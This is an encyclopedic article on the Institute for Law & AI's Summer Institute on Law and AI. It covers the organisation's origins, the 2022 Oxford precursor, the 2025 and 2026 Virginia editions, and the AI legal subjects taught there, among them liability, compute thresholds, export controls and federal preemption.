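# The Institute for Law & AI's Summer Institute on Law and AI, 2025

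## The organiser and its first summer institute, Oxford 2022

The Summer Institute on Law and AI was a five-day residential programme that the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research organisation, ran at Airlie, Virginia, in July 2025. LawAI planned it for about 80 US lawyers, law students and academics. The stated aim in LawAI's *[Closed] Summer Institute on Law and AI*, the page inviting applications, was to give legal scholars the knowledge and contacts to help make advances in AI safe and beneficial. LawAI, then under a different name, had run an earlier summer institute in Oxford in September 2022. That institute covered a wider set of subjects for a different mix of students, and LawAI published a good deal about how it went.

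### From the Legal Priorities Project to LawAI

According to LawAI's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the organisation began at Harvard Law School in 2019. Christoph Winter, now its director, and Eric Martínez met there and, with help from Cullen O'Keefe and Jonas Freund, started the Legal Priorities Project to work out which areas of legal research would matter most. *Institute for Law and AI* is a reference entry on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement. Effective altruists try to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited time and money. The entry traces the idea for the organisation to an effective altruism group at the law school in about 2018, which LawAI's current account does not mention. The Legal Priorities Project dated its official launch to late 2020.

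The movement's ideas shaped the project, which started from longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Much of its work concerned existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential) and how law might reduce it. Besides research, the project did field-building, which means drawing people into a line of work, then training and connecting them. The summer institute is part of its field-building.

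The organisation narrowed its focus when it changed its name. LawAI says its founders looked at problems from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, became convinced that AI was the most important legal challenge of the time, and saw a gap in rigorous legal research on it. LawAI gives no date for the change, but it probably happened in the ten weeks between November 28, 2023, when a forum post still linked to the old website, and February 7, 2024, when LawAI's *Announcing the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 Summer Research Fellowship* used the new name and explained the old one in brackets. The legal entity seems to have kept its original name, since Charity Navigator's entry *Legal Priorities Inc* carries LawAI's mission statement.

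LawAI today has three research teams. One works on US law and policy, one on the European Union's AI Act, and one, called Legal Frontiers, on longer-range ideas such as "law-following AI", meaning AI agents designed to refuse illegal actions. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, LawAI had 28 staff, up from 20 a year earlier, and expenses of $5.1 million. The Legal Priorities Project, which organised the Oxford institute, was much smaller. According to its annual report for 2022, it had the equivalent of 6.1 full-time staff, 1.1 of them for field-building, and spent about $1.1 million.

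### Six days in Oxford

The organisers ran the Legal Priorities Summer Institute as an experiment. They wanted to reach a larger audience than their earlier programmes had, and one less familiar with their ideas. They also considered a survey by Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, which suggested that in-person events were a strong way to engage people.

The call for applications, the Legal Priorities Project's *Deadline Extended*, offered up to 40 places in Oxford from September 3 to 8, 2022. Undergraduate and graduate law students anywhere in the world could apply. So could people working in the legal profession who had earned a law degree between May 2020 and June 2022, and students of public policy and similar subjects who could show some relevant knowledge. Each participant received $2,500 on top of travel, food and lodging. Payment depended on attending the whole programme and filling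 in an evaluation afterwards, which matters when interpreting the feedback.

The Legal Priorities Project used the event's page to advertise daily presentations, discussion groups, debates and workshops on four sources of catastrophe: transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society), pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. The programme also included career advice. The project openly aimed to influence students' careers as well as teach them, and said on the page that it would show them how to use law to improve the long-term future.

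The organisers never seem to have published a full timetable, but they did name some of the sessions:

- Cecil Abungu, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Legal Priorities Project, gave "Reflections on Longtermist AI Governance Research from a Global South Perspective".
- Goodwin Gibbins, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, spoke on "Catastrophic Climate Change".
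- Laurens Prins, of the Legal Priorities Project, gave "Developing an Impact Litigation Strategy to Limit Catastrophic Biorisk". Impact litigation means bringing lawsuits in order to change law or policy beyond the case at hand.
- José Villalobos, also on the project's staff, explained how it chose its international law projects.

Researchers from the Cambridge centre also held a panel on AI governance, and an adviser from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, ran a planning workshop. The named sessions include none on nuclear war. AI was one of several subjects and had a talk as well as the panel.

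### Who applied and who took part

The call drew 473 applications, and 35 people (7.4%) from 18 countries took part. Nearly half the applicants (227) were undergraduates, which is unsurprising because law is a first degree in much of the world. Another 131 were master's students and 65 were doctoral students. Only 29 were studying for a JD, the standard American law degree.

The organisers emphasised that 200 applicants (42%) came from the world's top 20 law schools and 113 (24%) from the top five. Local interest explains a fair part of these figures, since 94 of the 113 were from Oxford, where the event took place. Without the Oxford applicants, the top-20 share drops from 42% to 28% (106 of 379), which is still high for a new programme by a small organisation.

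The figures on prior exposure to longtermism are more revealing. Of the 473 applicants, 402 had very little or none. Of the 35 participants, 14 did. Subtraction gives the rest:

| Previous exposure to longtermism | Applicants | Participants | Share taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little or none | 402 | 14 | 3.5% |
| More than that | 71 | 21 | 29.6% |
| All | 473 | 35 | 7.4% |

An applicant who already knew something about longtermism was about eight and a half times as likely to attend as one who did not. The organisers may have preferred insiders, but there are other possible explanations. They said they were looking for "demonstrated interest and potential", and applicants who had already read about AI governance or pandemic law could demonstrate interest more easily, even to a selector who gave no credit for longtermism. The 71 may also have been further along in their studies or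 put more effort into their applications. The form was deliberately quick to fill in, and the offer of a paid week in Oxford probably attracted many casual applicants. Separating these explanations would require exposure figures broken down by degree, school and quality of application, but the organisers published only totals.

The annual report contains a hint in the other direction. It describes a shortage of senior researchers familiar with longtermism or existential risk as the organisation's main bottleneck, and adds that most job applicants were new to its priorities, which limited what it could offer them. So familiarity clearly counted in hiring, though choosing students for a one-week course is a different decision. Whatever the cause, selecting students without regard to prior exposure would have produced about 30 newcomers among the 35. The institute got 14, which is not many for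 a programme meant to reach people new to the subject.

### What participants said, and what went wrong

Participants gave an average of 9.1 when asked, on a scale from 1 to 10, how likely they were to recommend the institute to a colleague with similar interests. The organisers did not say how many answered, but most of the 35 probably did if the question was part of the evaluation they had to complete to receive the $2,500. A bigger problem is that nearly everything the organisation ran scored about this high. Its conference on longtermism and law that June got 8.9 on the same question, and its 2020 research fellowship got 7 out of 7 on a similar one. People tend to give generous ratings after a free week in interesting company, so we can conclude little from the score except that the event was pleasant and well run.

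The answers from four months later are more useful because they describe things people did. One participant had turned down a job at a corporate law firm, was looking for policy work instead, and had chosen a master's dissertation topic hoping it would have some impact. Another had started a working group on law and AI, "not directly AI safety" but a way of introducing lawyers to the subject. Others mentioned a fellowship at the Legal Priorities Project, a research assistant post and a biosecurity policy project.

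The organisers published what they described as a selection of seven such answers, which represent at most a fifth of the cohort. There was no comparison group. A law student who applies for a week on existential risk may already be wavering about corporate practice, and some of these people would surely have changed course anyway. In feedback collected right after the event, one participant said the institute had helped to catalyse existing thoughts about a career change. Rejected applicants, particularly those who came close to getting in, would have made a natural comparison, but the organisation published no follow-up of them.

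The organisation was fairly frank about its failings. Funding for the institute became available only in late April, a little over four months before the start, so every deadline was tight. Staff had too little time afterwards to follow up with participants and other applicants. They had also tried to finish an updated research agenda before September but postponed it repeatedly, which was stressful for its authors. After the institute, the organisation paused its other outreach for lack of staff. The funding would have covered more participants, but the size of the venue and the team limited the number.

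### The turn to AI and US law

By May 2023, when its annual report for 2022 appeared, the organisation was rethinking its strategy, partly because its researchers now expected transformative AI much sooner than before. It also thought that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made legal academics and policymakers take AI seriously, and that specialists had begun to agree on some useful interventions, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power. It reasoned that if transformative AI was coming soon, an American company would probably build it, which made US law more important. The report mentions Section 230 (the statute that shields online platforms from liability for their users' content), the First Amendment and the major questions doctrine, under which courts require clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides matters of great importance.

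The remaining reasons concerned longtermism itself. The organisation thought it had already made much of the case for legal protection of future generations and expected diminishing returns from making it again. It had also found academics and policymakers less receptive to explicitly longtermist work since the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. The move towards AI was therefore based partly on a judgement about risk and partly on what an audience would listen to, though it is unclear from the public reasoning how much each mattered. An American programme was at least not purely a reaction to FTX, because the organisation had already said in its call for the Oxford institute that it hoped to organise US-focused events.

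An earlier version of the EA Forum's *Institute for Law and AI* entry put the organisation's funding as of July 2022 at nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, and over $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grantmaker concerned with humanity's long-term survival. The Future Fund sum was more than the organisation spent in all of 2022. EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021) also lists $135,000 for hiring staff. Open Philanthropy recommended three grants: $170,000 for general support, $75,000 for the Summer Research Fellowship (a separate research programme lasting some weeks) and $34,000 for research on litigation in South Asia. In its annual report, the organisation acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers, some of which were cutting back, and said it wanted a broader base of funders.

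It is hard to tell how far it has managed that. For 2025, LawAI thanks foundations and individual donors but names none of them. One known supporter is Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give money away. Its *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* recommends the organisation to donors, partly because lawyers LawAI trained have gone on to influential policy jobs. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* includes field-building among the work Founders Pledge has funded.

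The organisers intended the Oxford institute to become a regular event. In May 2023, their best guess was that they would run it again that year with about 35 people, then expand substantially in 2024, possibly to about 100, if it went well and they could hire more staff. No public record of a 2023 or 2024 edition has been found. The Summer Research Fellowship did continue. The Legal Priorities Project invited applications for the *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023*, which offered a $10,000 stipend for 8 to 12 weeks of work on existential risks from AI, and LawAI advertised another round for 2024. The most likely explanation is that a small team kept the fellowship and let the institute lapse, though LawAI has not said so. LawAI writes in its annual report for 2025 that it "launched" three flagship events that year, including the Summer Institute on Law and AI, which is consistent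 with a gap.

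## Dates, place, admission and participants in 2025

The institute, which LawAI launched in 2025, ran from the evening of Friday, July 11, to the morning of Tuesday, July 15. LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI* describes it as a five-day gathering, but arrival and departure took up most of the first and last days, leaving three full days for the programme. The law firm Jenner & Block gave the same dates and place in *Steven Arango and Nikita Lalwani to Speak at Summer Institute*, a notice about two of its associates that is one of the few sources outside LawAI to confirm these details.

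Airlie is a conference centre in the Northern Virginia countryside, about 45 minutes from Washington Dulles International Airport. LawAI provided transport from the airport. It planned for about 80 people and offered to pay their "eligible" travel expenses, including flights, lodging and meals, but didn't define "eligible". A practising lawyer needed to take off only the Monday and parts of the Friday and Tuesday.

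LawAI mentioned no stipend. The Oxford participants had each received $2,500, and paying 80 people at that rate would have cost $200,000. A stipend was probably also less necessary for a long weekend in Virginia, where many participants already had jobs, than for six days in Oxford with students from 18 countries. But without a payment to make conditional on an evaluation, as in Oxford, LawAI had no way to make people give feedback once they had left Airlie.

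### Who could apply

LawAI invited applications from US lawyers, law students and academics who were interested in how law and policy deal with AI. They needed no background in AI, since LawAI said it welcomed applicants with different skills and levels of experience and knowledge. It isn't clear how strictly LawAI applied "US", which could refer to nationality, residence or legal training and may not have covered the academics.

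The rule favoured an older group than the one in Oxford, however LawAI read it. Americans study law after a first degree, so an American law student is usually in their twenties and a year or two from practice, whereas nearly half of the 2022 applicants were undergraduates. The programme also had to suit both law professors and students who had never read a paper on AI, so LawAI fitted some of the sessions, such as the smaller working groups and workshops, to each participant's background and experience. Participants could also give short talks on their own working papers and projects, which would mostly have appealed to people already doing research. LawAI hasn't said how it sorted people into groups or how many groups there were.

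Applications are now closed, and LawAI's page for the event has no application form, deadline or selection criteria. LawAI has not published the number of applicants or the acceptance rate either. In 2022 it released enough data to show that applicants with some previous exposure to longtermism were far more likely to attend, but outsiders cannot check whether the same was true in 2025.

The closest available application figures are for LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship, which received 4,971 applications in 2025. Including a new winter fellowship, LawAI's fellowships seem to have received 6,089 applications, up from 638 in 2024. But the fellowships paid participants for two or three months and were open to people from any country, so these figures don't show how hard it was to get a place at Airlie.

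### How many came, and who

The final attendance is also unpublished. LawAI reported more than 200 participants and more than 50 experts and moderators for its three main events of 2025 combined (the institute, a forum on EU law and a workshop on law-following AI). The planned numbers were about 80, 50 and 25 respectively, or about 155 in total.

The difference may mean that the events drew nearly a third more participants than planned, or that LawAI counted the experts and moderators among the 200 participants. The second explanation fits the figures closely, because 155 planned participants plus 50 experts and moderators is 205, but that could easily be a coincidence. If the events did outgrow their plans and most of the extra people went to Virginia, the institute could have had well over 100 participants. The planned figure of about 80 remains the best available estimate.

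LawAI doesn't seem to have published a list of participants. In its annual report, it names Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and Turing Award winner, as one of the speakers, and quotes another participant, Michael Goodyear, an associate professor at New York Law School. It doesn't say whether Goodyear was a speaker. Steven Arango and Nikita Lalwani, associates at the large law firm Jenner & Block, were due to speak. Apart from Bengio, these people's backgrounds are consistent with the eligibility rule, but they are too few to show the mix of students, practitioners and academics.

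### What participants said

LawAI published two favourable comments on the institute. Goodyear thanked the organisers for assembling "a great group of folks" and mentioned many robust conversations, not all of them about AI. An anonymous participant said they enjoyed the conference and got a lot out of it, partly by "forming valuable connections" and learning what others were working on and excited about.

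Both comments are mainly about the other people there, and neither mentions a particular session or legal question. LawAI wanted the institute to give participants networks as well as knowledge, and the comments are evidence only about the networks. LawAI also chose the comments for its annual report, which was unlikely to include complaints.

Comments on LawAI's other programmes that year were more specific about results. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, left the workshop on law-following AI with "paper ideas, collaborations, and future research agendas". Julius Hattingh, a summer research fellow, was quite confident that the fellowship had changed the course of his career. Some difference is natural, since a fellow spends months with LawAI and an Airlie participant spent three days.

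No score for the Summer Institute is public. The annual report highlights one for the EU law track of the Summer Research Fellowship, whose participants averaged 9.6 when asked how likely they were to recommend the programme to colleagues and friends. LawAI published no such figure for the fellowship's other two tracks or for any of LawAI's three events. The 9.6 is no reason to think that the Summer Institute scored about as well, because if LawAI asked the same question everywhere, it would naturally have put the highest score in its summary.

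The lack of a follow-up matters more than the missing score. More than a year after Airlie, LawAI has not published any answers from that group like those it collected four months after Oxford.

### The institute among LawAI's other programmes

LawAI held its other two events in Cambridge, England, in August. For the *Workshop on Law-Following AI*, it invited scholars to work on that single research idea and on questions such as which laws AI agents should follow and how strictly. The *Cambridge Forum on Law and AI* was much closer in form to the institute, with the same mixture of talks, question sessions, small groups and short presentations by participants. It covered EU law, particularly the rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

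| Event in 2025 | Dates | Place | Planned attendance | What LawAI offered to pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Institute on Law and AI | July 11–15 | Airlie, Virginia | About 80 | Eligible travel, lodging and meals |
| Workshop on Law-Following AI | August 6–8 | Christ's College, Cambridge | About 25 | Meals, plus travel and lodging for those whose institutions could not pay |
| Cambridge Forum on Law and AI | August 14–18 | Downing College, Cambridge | About 50 | Eligible travel, lodging and meals |

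The institute was the largest of the three and the only one for a specifically American audience. The workshop was for people who would produce research on its topic, and LawAI offered presenters $1,000. Cambridge's Centre for the Future of Intelligence co-hosted the workshop, and the Advanced Research + Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, provided some of the funding. LawAI names no co-host or outside funder for the institute.

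LawAI put recordings of talks from both Cambridge events on YouTube but mentions none from the institute at Airlie, and it hasn't explained why. Speakers who have worked in government may talk more freely without a camera, or LawAI may not have filmed the talks. Outsiders can find little about the institute beyond its advance description and a page in the annual report.

The Summer Research Fellowship was a different programme, in which fellows worked full-time for 8 to 12 weeks, mostly from home, on a legal research project with a LawAI mentor. It had three tracks, one for each of LawAI's research teams: US law, EU law and Legal Frontiers. For the US track, LawAI paid $1,500 a week and set an application deadline of January 24, 2025. Applicants submitted a CV and a short form, then had two interviews.

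In its call, LawAI listed "invitations to upcoming events" among several possible opportunities for working together later, but it did not promise these fellows a place at the institute. The dates suggest a closer connection, since the US fellows had to spend the week of July 7 to 11 together in Washington and the institute opened nearby on the evening of July 11.

The other two tracks had similar timing. LawAI scheduled the Legal Frontiers fellows' in-person workshop in Cambridge for August 7 and 8, the two main days of the workshop on law-following AI. It scheduled the EU fellows' week in Cambridge for August 11 to 14, ending the day the Cambridge Forum began. (The call for the EU law track also lists August 25 to 29 for that week, so one set of dates must be left over from another plan.) LawAI very likely arranged the fellowships around the events and expected many fellows to stay on,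 so some of the 80 people at Airlie were probably already working for LawAI that summer, but the number is unknown.

LawAI spent $5.1 million in 2025, about 71% of it on staff. The remaining 29%, roughly $1.5 million, covered the three events, the fellows' pay, offices, contractors and other costs. LawAI gives no separate figure for the institute, and the time its employees spent organising it would fall under staff costs.

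### The 2026 edition

LawAI repeated the institute the following summer with few visible changes. According to LawAI's *Summer Institute on Law and AI 2026*, it was to run from the evening of Wednesday, July 15, to the morning of Saturday, July 18, in Warrenton, Virginia, for about 90 people. That was a slightly larger group than in 2025, with two full days of programme instead of three. LawAI may well have used the same venue, since Airlie is just outside Warrenton and the distance from Dulles airport is the same.

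The eligibility rule, the payment of expenses and the list of subjects stayed the same, and most of the description repeats the 2025 text word for word. LawAI left out the sentence about confirmed speakers but included a deadline of May 8, just under ten weeks before the start.

The clearest change was for the fellows. In *Institute for Law & AI's Summer Research Fellowship 2026 (US)*, Ogar (2025) reposted LawAI's call for applications on Opportunity Desk, a website that lists scholarships and fellowships. The benefits included admission to the institute with travel paid. LawAI had also moved the fellows' in-person week to late June, so they could no longer go straight on to the institute and needed a second trip. LawAI similarly offered its EU fellows admission to the 2026 Cambridge Forum.

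Guaranteed places for fellows would have left fewer than 90 for everyone else and made the institute partly a training course for people LawAI had already chosen through a much more competitive process. The size of both effects depends on the number of US fellows in 2026, which LawAI did not announce in the call.

By 2026, some beginners could also start with LawAI's *Summer School on Law-Following AI*, held in Cambridge over two days that June, just before the year's workshop on the same subject. It invited 10 to 15 early-stage scholars, including undergraduates. The summer school introduced one idea, while the institute was still LawAI's only general event on AI law for Americans.

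LawAI does not seem to have published any account of how the 2026 institute went or how many people attended. It described the 2025 institute in an annual report published the following year, so the next report may cover the 2026 one.

It is uncertain whether there will be an institute in 2027. On August 31, 2026, *Institute for Law & AI Summer Fellowship 2027 (Stipend available)* (Ogar, 2026) listed admission to a Summer Institute in Washington in July among the benefits for the next US fellows. By late October, LawAI's own website had a nearly identical list without the institute. LawAI may have dropped or postponed the event, or it may only have stopped guaranteeing fellows a place.

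## What the 2025 institute taught and who spoke

LawAI does not seem to have published an agenda, a reading list or recordings from the institute. The closest thing to a reading list is an invitation in the advance description to look at LawAI's recent publications and research directions.

The Cambridge events produced more public material. Recordings are on YouTube, and the workshop on law-following AI led to Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which summarizes its main themes. More than forty scholars attended the workshop, which was planned for 25.

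### The formats

LawAI advertised presentations, question sessions and "fireside chats" (informal interviews in front of an audience). Researchers, practitioners and policymakers would introduce the field's central ideas and then discuss them with participants.

Participants had a more active role in the smaller formats. In short "lightning talks", they could present their own work and get comments on it. The one-to-one conversations were presumably meant to help them make contacts.

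In its annual report, LawAI mentions talks, chats, question sessions and small discussion groups at the institute, but lightning talks and one-to-one conversations only at the Cambridge Forum. These probably happened at Airlie too, since they cost almost nothing to run, but only the advance description supports this.

### The speakers

Yoshua Bengio is the only speaker LawAI has named. He won the Turing Award for work on neural networks and later became one of the best-known scientists warning about the dangers of AI. LawAI lists him among "world-leading researchers on AI law and governance", though he is a computer scientist. It doesn't say what his talk was about.

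On July 8, three days before the institute began, Jenner announced two more speakers from its AI task force, Steven Arango and Nikita Lalwani. Arango had been a lawyer in the US Marine Corps. Lalwani had worked on semiconductor and AI policy at the White House National Security Council and had advised the Commerce Department office that runs the CHIPS programme, which subsidises American chip manufacturing.

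Lalwani may also be one of LawAI's unnamed speakers. In its advance description, LawAI promised "a former member of the National Security Council who worked on export controls". Lalwani is the obvious candidate because export controls were a large part of American semiconductor policy in those years, but LawAI has never confirmed this and other former officials would fit. LawAI repeated the description in the past tense after the event, so if the match is right, Lalwani did speak. The only evidence for Arango is the firm's announcement.

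LawAI also mentioned "leaders of AI policy think tanks" without naming any. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who was interim director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would fit that description. Toner and Max Katz, a policy adviser to the US Senate, spoke during the in-person part of LawAI's Summer Research Fellowship that year, but there is no public evidence that either was at Airlie.

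### The subjects

LawAI announced three applied subjects, besides the general difficulty of applying law to a fast-changing technology. They have almost the same wording as the three workstreams of its US research team, so LawAI probably built the programme around its own research agenda, with outside speakers. Before the institute, LawAI mentioned export controls only in the description of the unnamed speaker, and it added them to the list of subjects afterwards.

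| Subject | Announced beforehand | Named in the annual report | LawAI's US workstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Yes | Yes | Liability and Insurance Law |
| Regulation of compute | Yes | No | Law and Compute |
| Export controls | Only in a speaker's background | Yes | None of that name |
| Institutions and procedures | Yes | No | Institutions and Procedures |

The gaps in the third column are weak evidence that LawAI dropped anything, because its list ends with "and more" and export controls on chips are one way of regulating compute. Jenner's notice repeats LawAI's advance wording, so it isn't an independent check.

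LawAI's research descriptions are the best available guide to these subjects. The numerical examples below are hypothetical and do not come from the sessions.

### Liability and insurance

Most regulation sets requirements for companies before anyone gets hurt, while liability makes them pay afterwards, which lets a court fit the remedy to what happened. The prospect of paying also gives companies a reason to prevent harm. LawAI studies how existing liability law and insurance markets will handle AI if nobody changes them, and where they will leave gaps.

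One gap opens when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for. Suppose a safety test costs $2 million and cuts the chance of a $500 million loss from 1% to 0.2%. Whether a company runs the test depends on how much of the loss it would bear:

| | Company that can pay $500 million | Company that can pay only $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment without the test | $5 million | $1 million |
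| Expected payment with the test | $1 million | $0.2 million |
| Saving from the test | $4 million | $0.8 million |
| Cost of the test | $2 million | $2 million |
| Does it run the test? | Yes | No |

The test prevents the same expected harm in both cases, but the poorer company loses money by running it. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because a court can order it to pay but can't collect money it doesn't have. In this example, the test makes financial sense only for a company that can pay at least $250 million.

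Compulsory insurance could help. If the poorer company had to buy cover for the full $500 million, its insurer would expect to pay out $4 million less if the company ran the test. Leaving aside costs and profit, the insurer could lower the premium by that amount, and the company would run the test. But the insurer would have to verify the test and estimate how much it reduced the risk, which is difficult for a kind of accident that has never happened. An insurer that charged the same premium with or without the test would make things worse, because the company would no longer risk even its own $100 million.

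A rule requiring the test would work regardless of the company's wealth or the insurer's skill. But the regulator would need to know that the test was worth running. If the test cut the risk only from 1% to 0.7%, it would prevent $1.5 million of expected harm at a cost of $2 million, so the rule would waste money. Companies often know more than regulators about which precautions work, which is a large part of the case for liability.

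LawAI has published work on both sides of the liability question. Its featured publications for 2025 include an article by Gabriel Weil that calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance. A year earlier, it published Weil's *The limits of liability*.

At the time of the institute, state lawmakers were emphasizing liability less. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) attributed this partly to the controversy over SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The leading bills in California, New York and Michigan instead required major developers to publish their safety and security plans.

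Liability has since returned to the debate. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) calls lawsuits a key near-term route to redress because federal AI legislation is moving slowly. In Congress, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The bill was still a discussion draft in early December 2026.

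### Regulation of compute

LawAI argues that regulators can detect, measure and withhold compute more easily than data and algorithms, the other main ingredients of AI. Training an advanced model takes a great deal of specialised hardware, which only a few companies can make. LawAI also studies what part compute thresholds should play in regulation and how to stop developers from getting round them.

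A common estimate of the compute needed to train a language model is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the numbers that a model adjusts as it learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, with about two used to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

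That total is above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that general-purpose models above it pose "systemic risk" and gives their developers extra duties. It is well below the 10^26 threshold in California's SB 53, which was still a bill when the institute met and became law that September. The developer could stay under the EU threshold by training the same model on about 8 trillion tokens, and would need more than 83 trillion to reach California's.

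The main objection is that compute is only a rough proxy for danger, and the relationship between the two changes. If a better training method produced equally capable models with half the compute, the model in the example would need only 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put it below the European threshold even though it would be no safer.

LawAI raised this problem itself in April 2025, in comments on a draft report for California's government. It warned that a threshold would go out of date by default. The threshold might keep covering large models that had turned out to be manageable, and it might miss smaller ones that had become dangerous through more efficient algorithms, distillation (training a small model to imitate a larger one) or heavier use of compute when answering questions, which a training-compute total leaves out.

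LawAI's answer was to keep updating the thresholds, which it called perhaps the most important element of an AI policy. Defenders also say thresholds should serve as a first filter. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. A threshold can therefore identify which models need a closer look, and tests can then determine what happens next. The EU's law works partly in this way. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can designate models below the threshold or change the threshold.

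LawAI's fullest treatment of compute thresholds is *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale, Lennart Heim and Christoph Winter. The case for using thresholds as a filter seems sound, though the people who test the models and revise the thresholds would still have much of the hard work to do.

By late 2026, there were alternatives to compute thresholds. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". That definition adjusts as models improve, but it is harder for a developer to apply before training than a FLOP count. The SAFE AI Act draft would let a federal body limit the "inputs" to developing frontier models. Compute is an obvious candidate, although the passage Hashim and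 colleagues quote doesn't mention it.

### Export controls

Export controls restrict the transfer of goods, software and technical knowledge to foreign countries or people, usually by requiring a government licence. In AI, they have mainly targeted chips, which the United States can deny to a rival to try to slow its AI development.

American chip policy was changing quickly when the institute met. Since October 2022, companies had needed a licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration extended the requirement to Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the earlier limits. In May it announced that it was scrapping a Biden-era rule that would have capped sales of advanced chips to much of the world. On July 14, the institute's last full day, Nvidia said the government had assured it that it would get licences to sell the H20 in China.

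In 2026 the government began to apply export controls to AI models themselves. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. The directive depended on treating access to a model on a company's servers as an export. Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic disabled the models for all customers worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

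Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress, a think tank strongly critical of the administration, argues that these events amount to a licensing system, even though a June 2 presidential order had disclaimed mandatory licensing.

There is less evidence for a standing system than the think tank's title suggests. It consists mainly of one order, one request and a framework that the government has kept secret. Still, after what had happened to Anthropic, OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as more than a suggestion. The think tank also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. In October, Conner (2026) still could not establish in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered.

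### Institutions, procedures and state law

The dispute over licensing is partly about what agencies can do with the powers they already have, the central question of LawAI's work on institutions and procedures. Federal agencies can act only under authority from Congress or the Constitution, so LawAI asks which existing powers would let them make rules for AI, demand information, check compliance and punish violations, and what new powers they would need. It favours giving regulators the skills and authority to find better answers later, because nobody can predict exactly what advanced AI will do.

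The June 2026 order is an example. Just Security argued that the administration would have needed an existing statute or a new one from Congress to create mandatory licensing lawfully. Yet the Commerce Department's control over exports was enough to take two models off the market for at least a few weeks. An old power can reach surprisingly far, but it may fit a new problem badly. The department's demand concerned users' nationality, while the worry about Mythos was that it could help hackers.

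Agencies also need money and skilled staff, because legal authority to test AI models is of little use without people who can test them. In LawAI's annual report, Winter compares the budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, with a pay package that Meta had reportedly offered to one researcher. CAISI's budget was roughly $10 million a year, about a twentieth of the offer.

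The most topical question in July 2025 was whether federal law should preempt, or displace, state AI laws. House Republicans had included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in a large budget bill. The Senate could pass the bill by a simple majority, but its Byrd Rule let senators challenge any provision that had too little to do with the budget. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* reported that the Senate Commerce Committee tried to avoid such a challenge by rewriting the moratorium as a condition that states had to meet to receive federal broadband money.

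LawAI published an analysis concluding that the proposal still raised significant problems under the rule, and it briefed congressional staff. The moratorium failed by 99 votes to 1 on July 1, a defeat discussed by the guests on R Street Institute's podcast episode *Scaling Laws*. The summer institute opened ten days after the vote. Someone at Airlie probably talked about the moratorium, though no session on it is publicly documented.

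Supporters of preemption worry that developers will face dozens of conflicting rules for a product they sell everywhere. Opponents reply that Congress has passed few rules, so blocking state laws could leave nothing in their place. LawAI's Charlie Bullock later proposed a compromise in which Congress would displace narrow categories of state law step by step and adopt substantive federal rules in exchange. This would address the opponents' main complaint only if Congress passed those rules.

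Federal efforts to preempt state AI laws continued after the Senate vote. In December 2025, President Trump ordered several agencies to act against these laws, according to *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, which Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues (2025) wrote for Jenner & Block's clients. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte proposed preempting state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July, Bullock (2026) wrote in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Great American AI Act was the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but that it would be harmful overall because it would displace so much state law.

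By December 2026, the leading proposals had become more favorable to state regulation. None of the three main frontier AI bills in Congress, including a revised one from Trahan, would override stronger state laws. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, giving the government explicit authority to do what it had been doing through export controls and requests.
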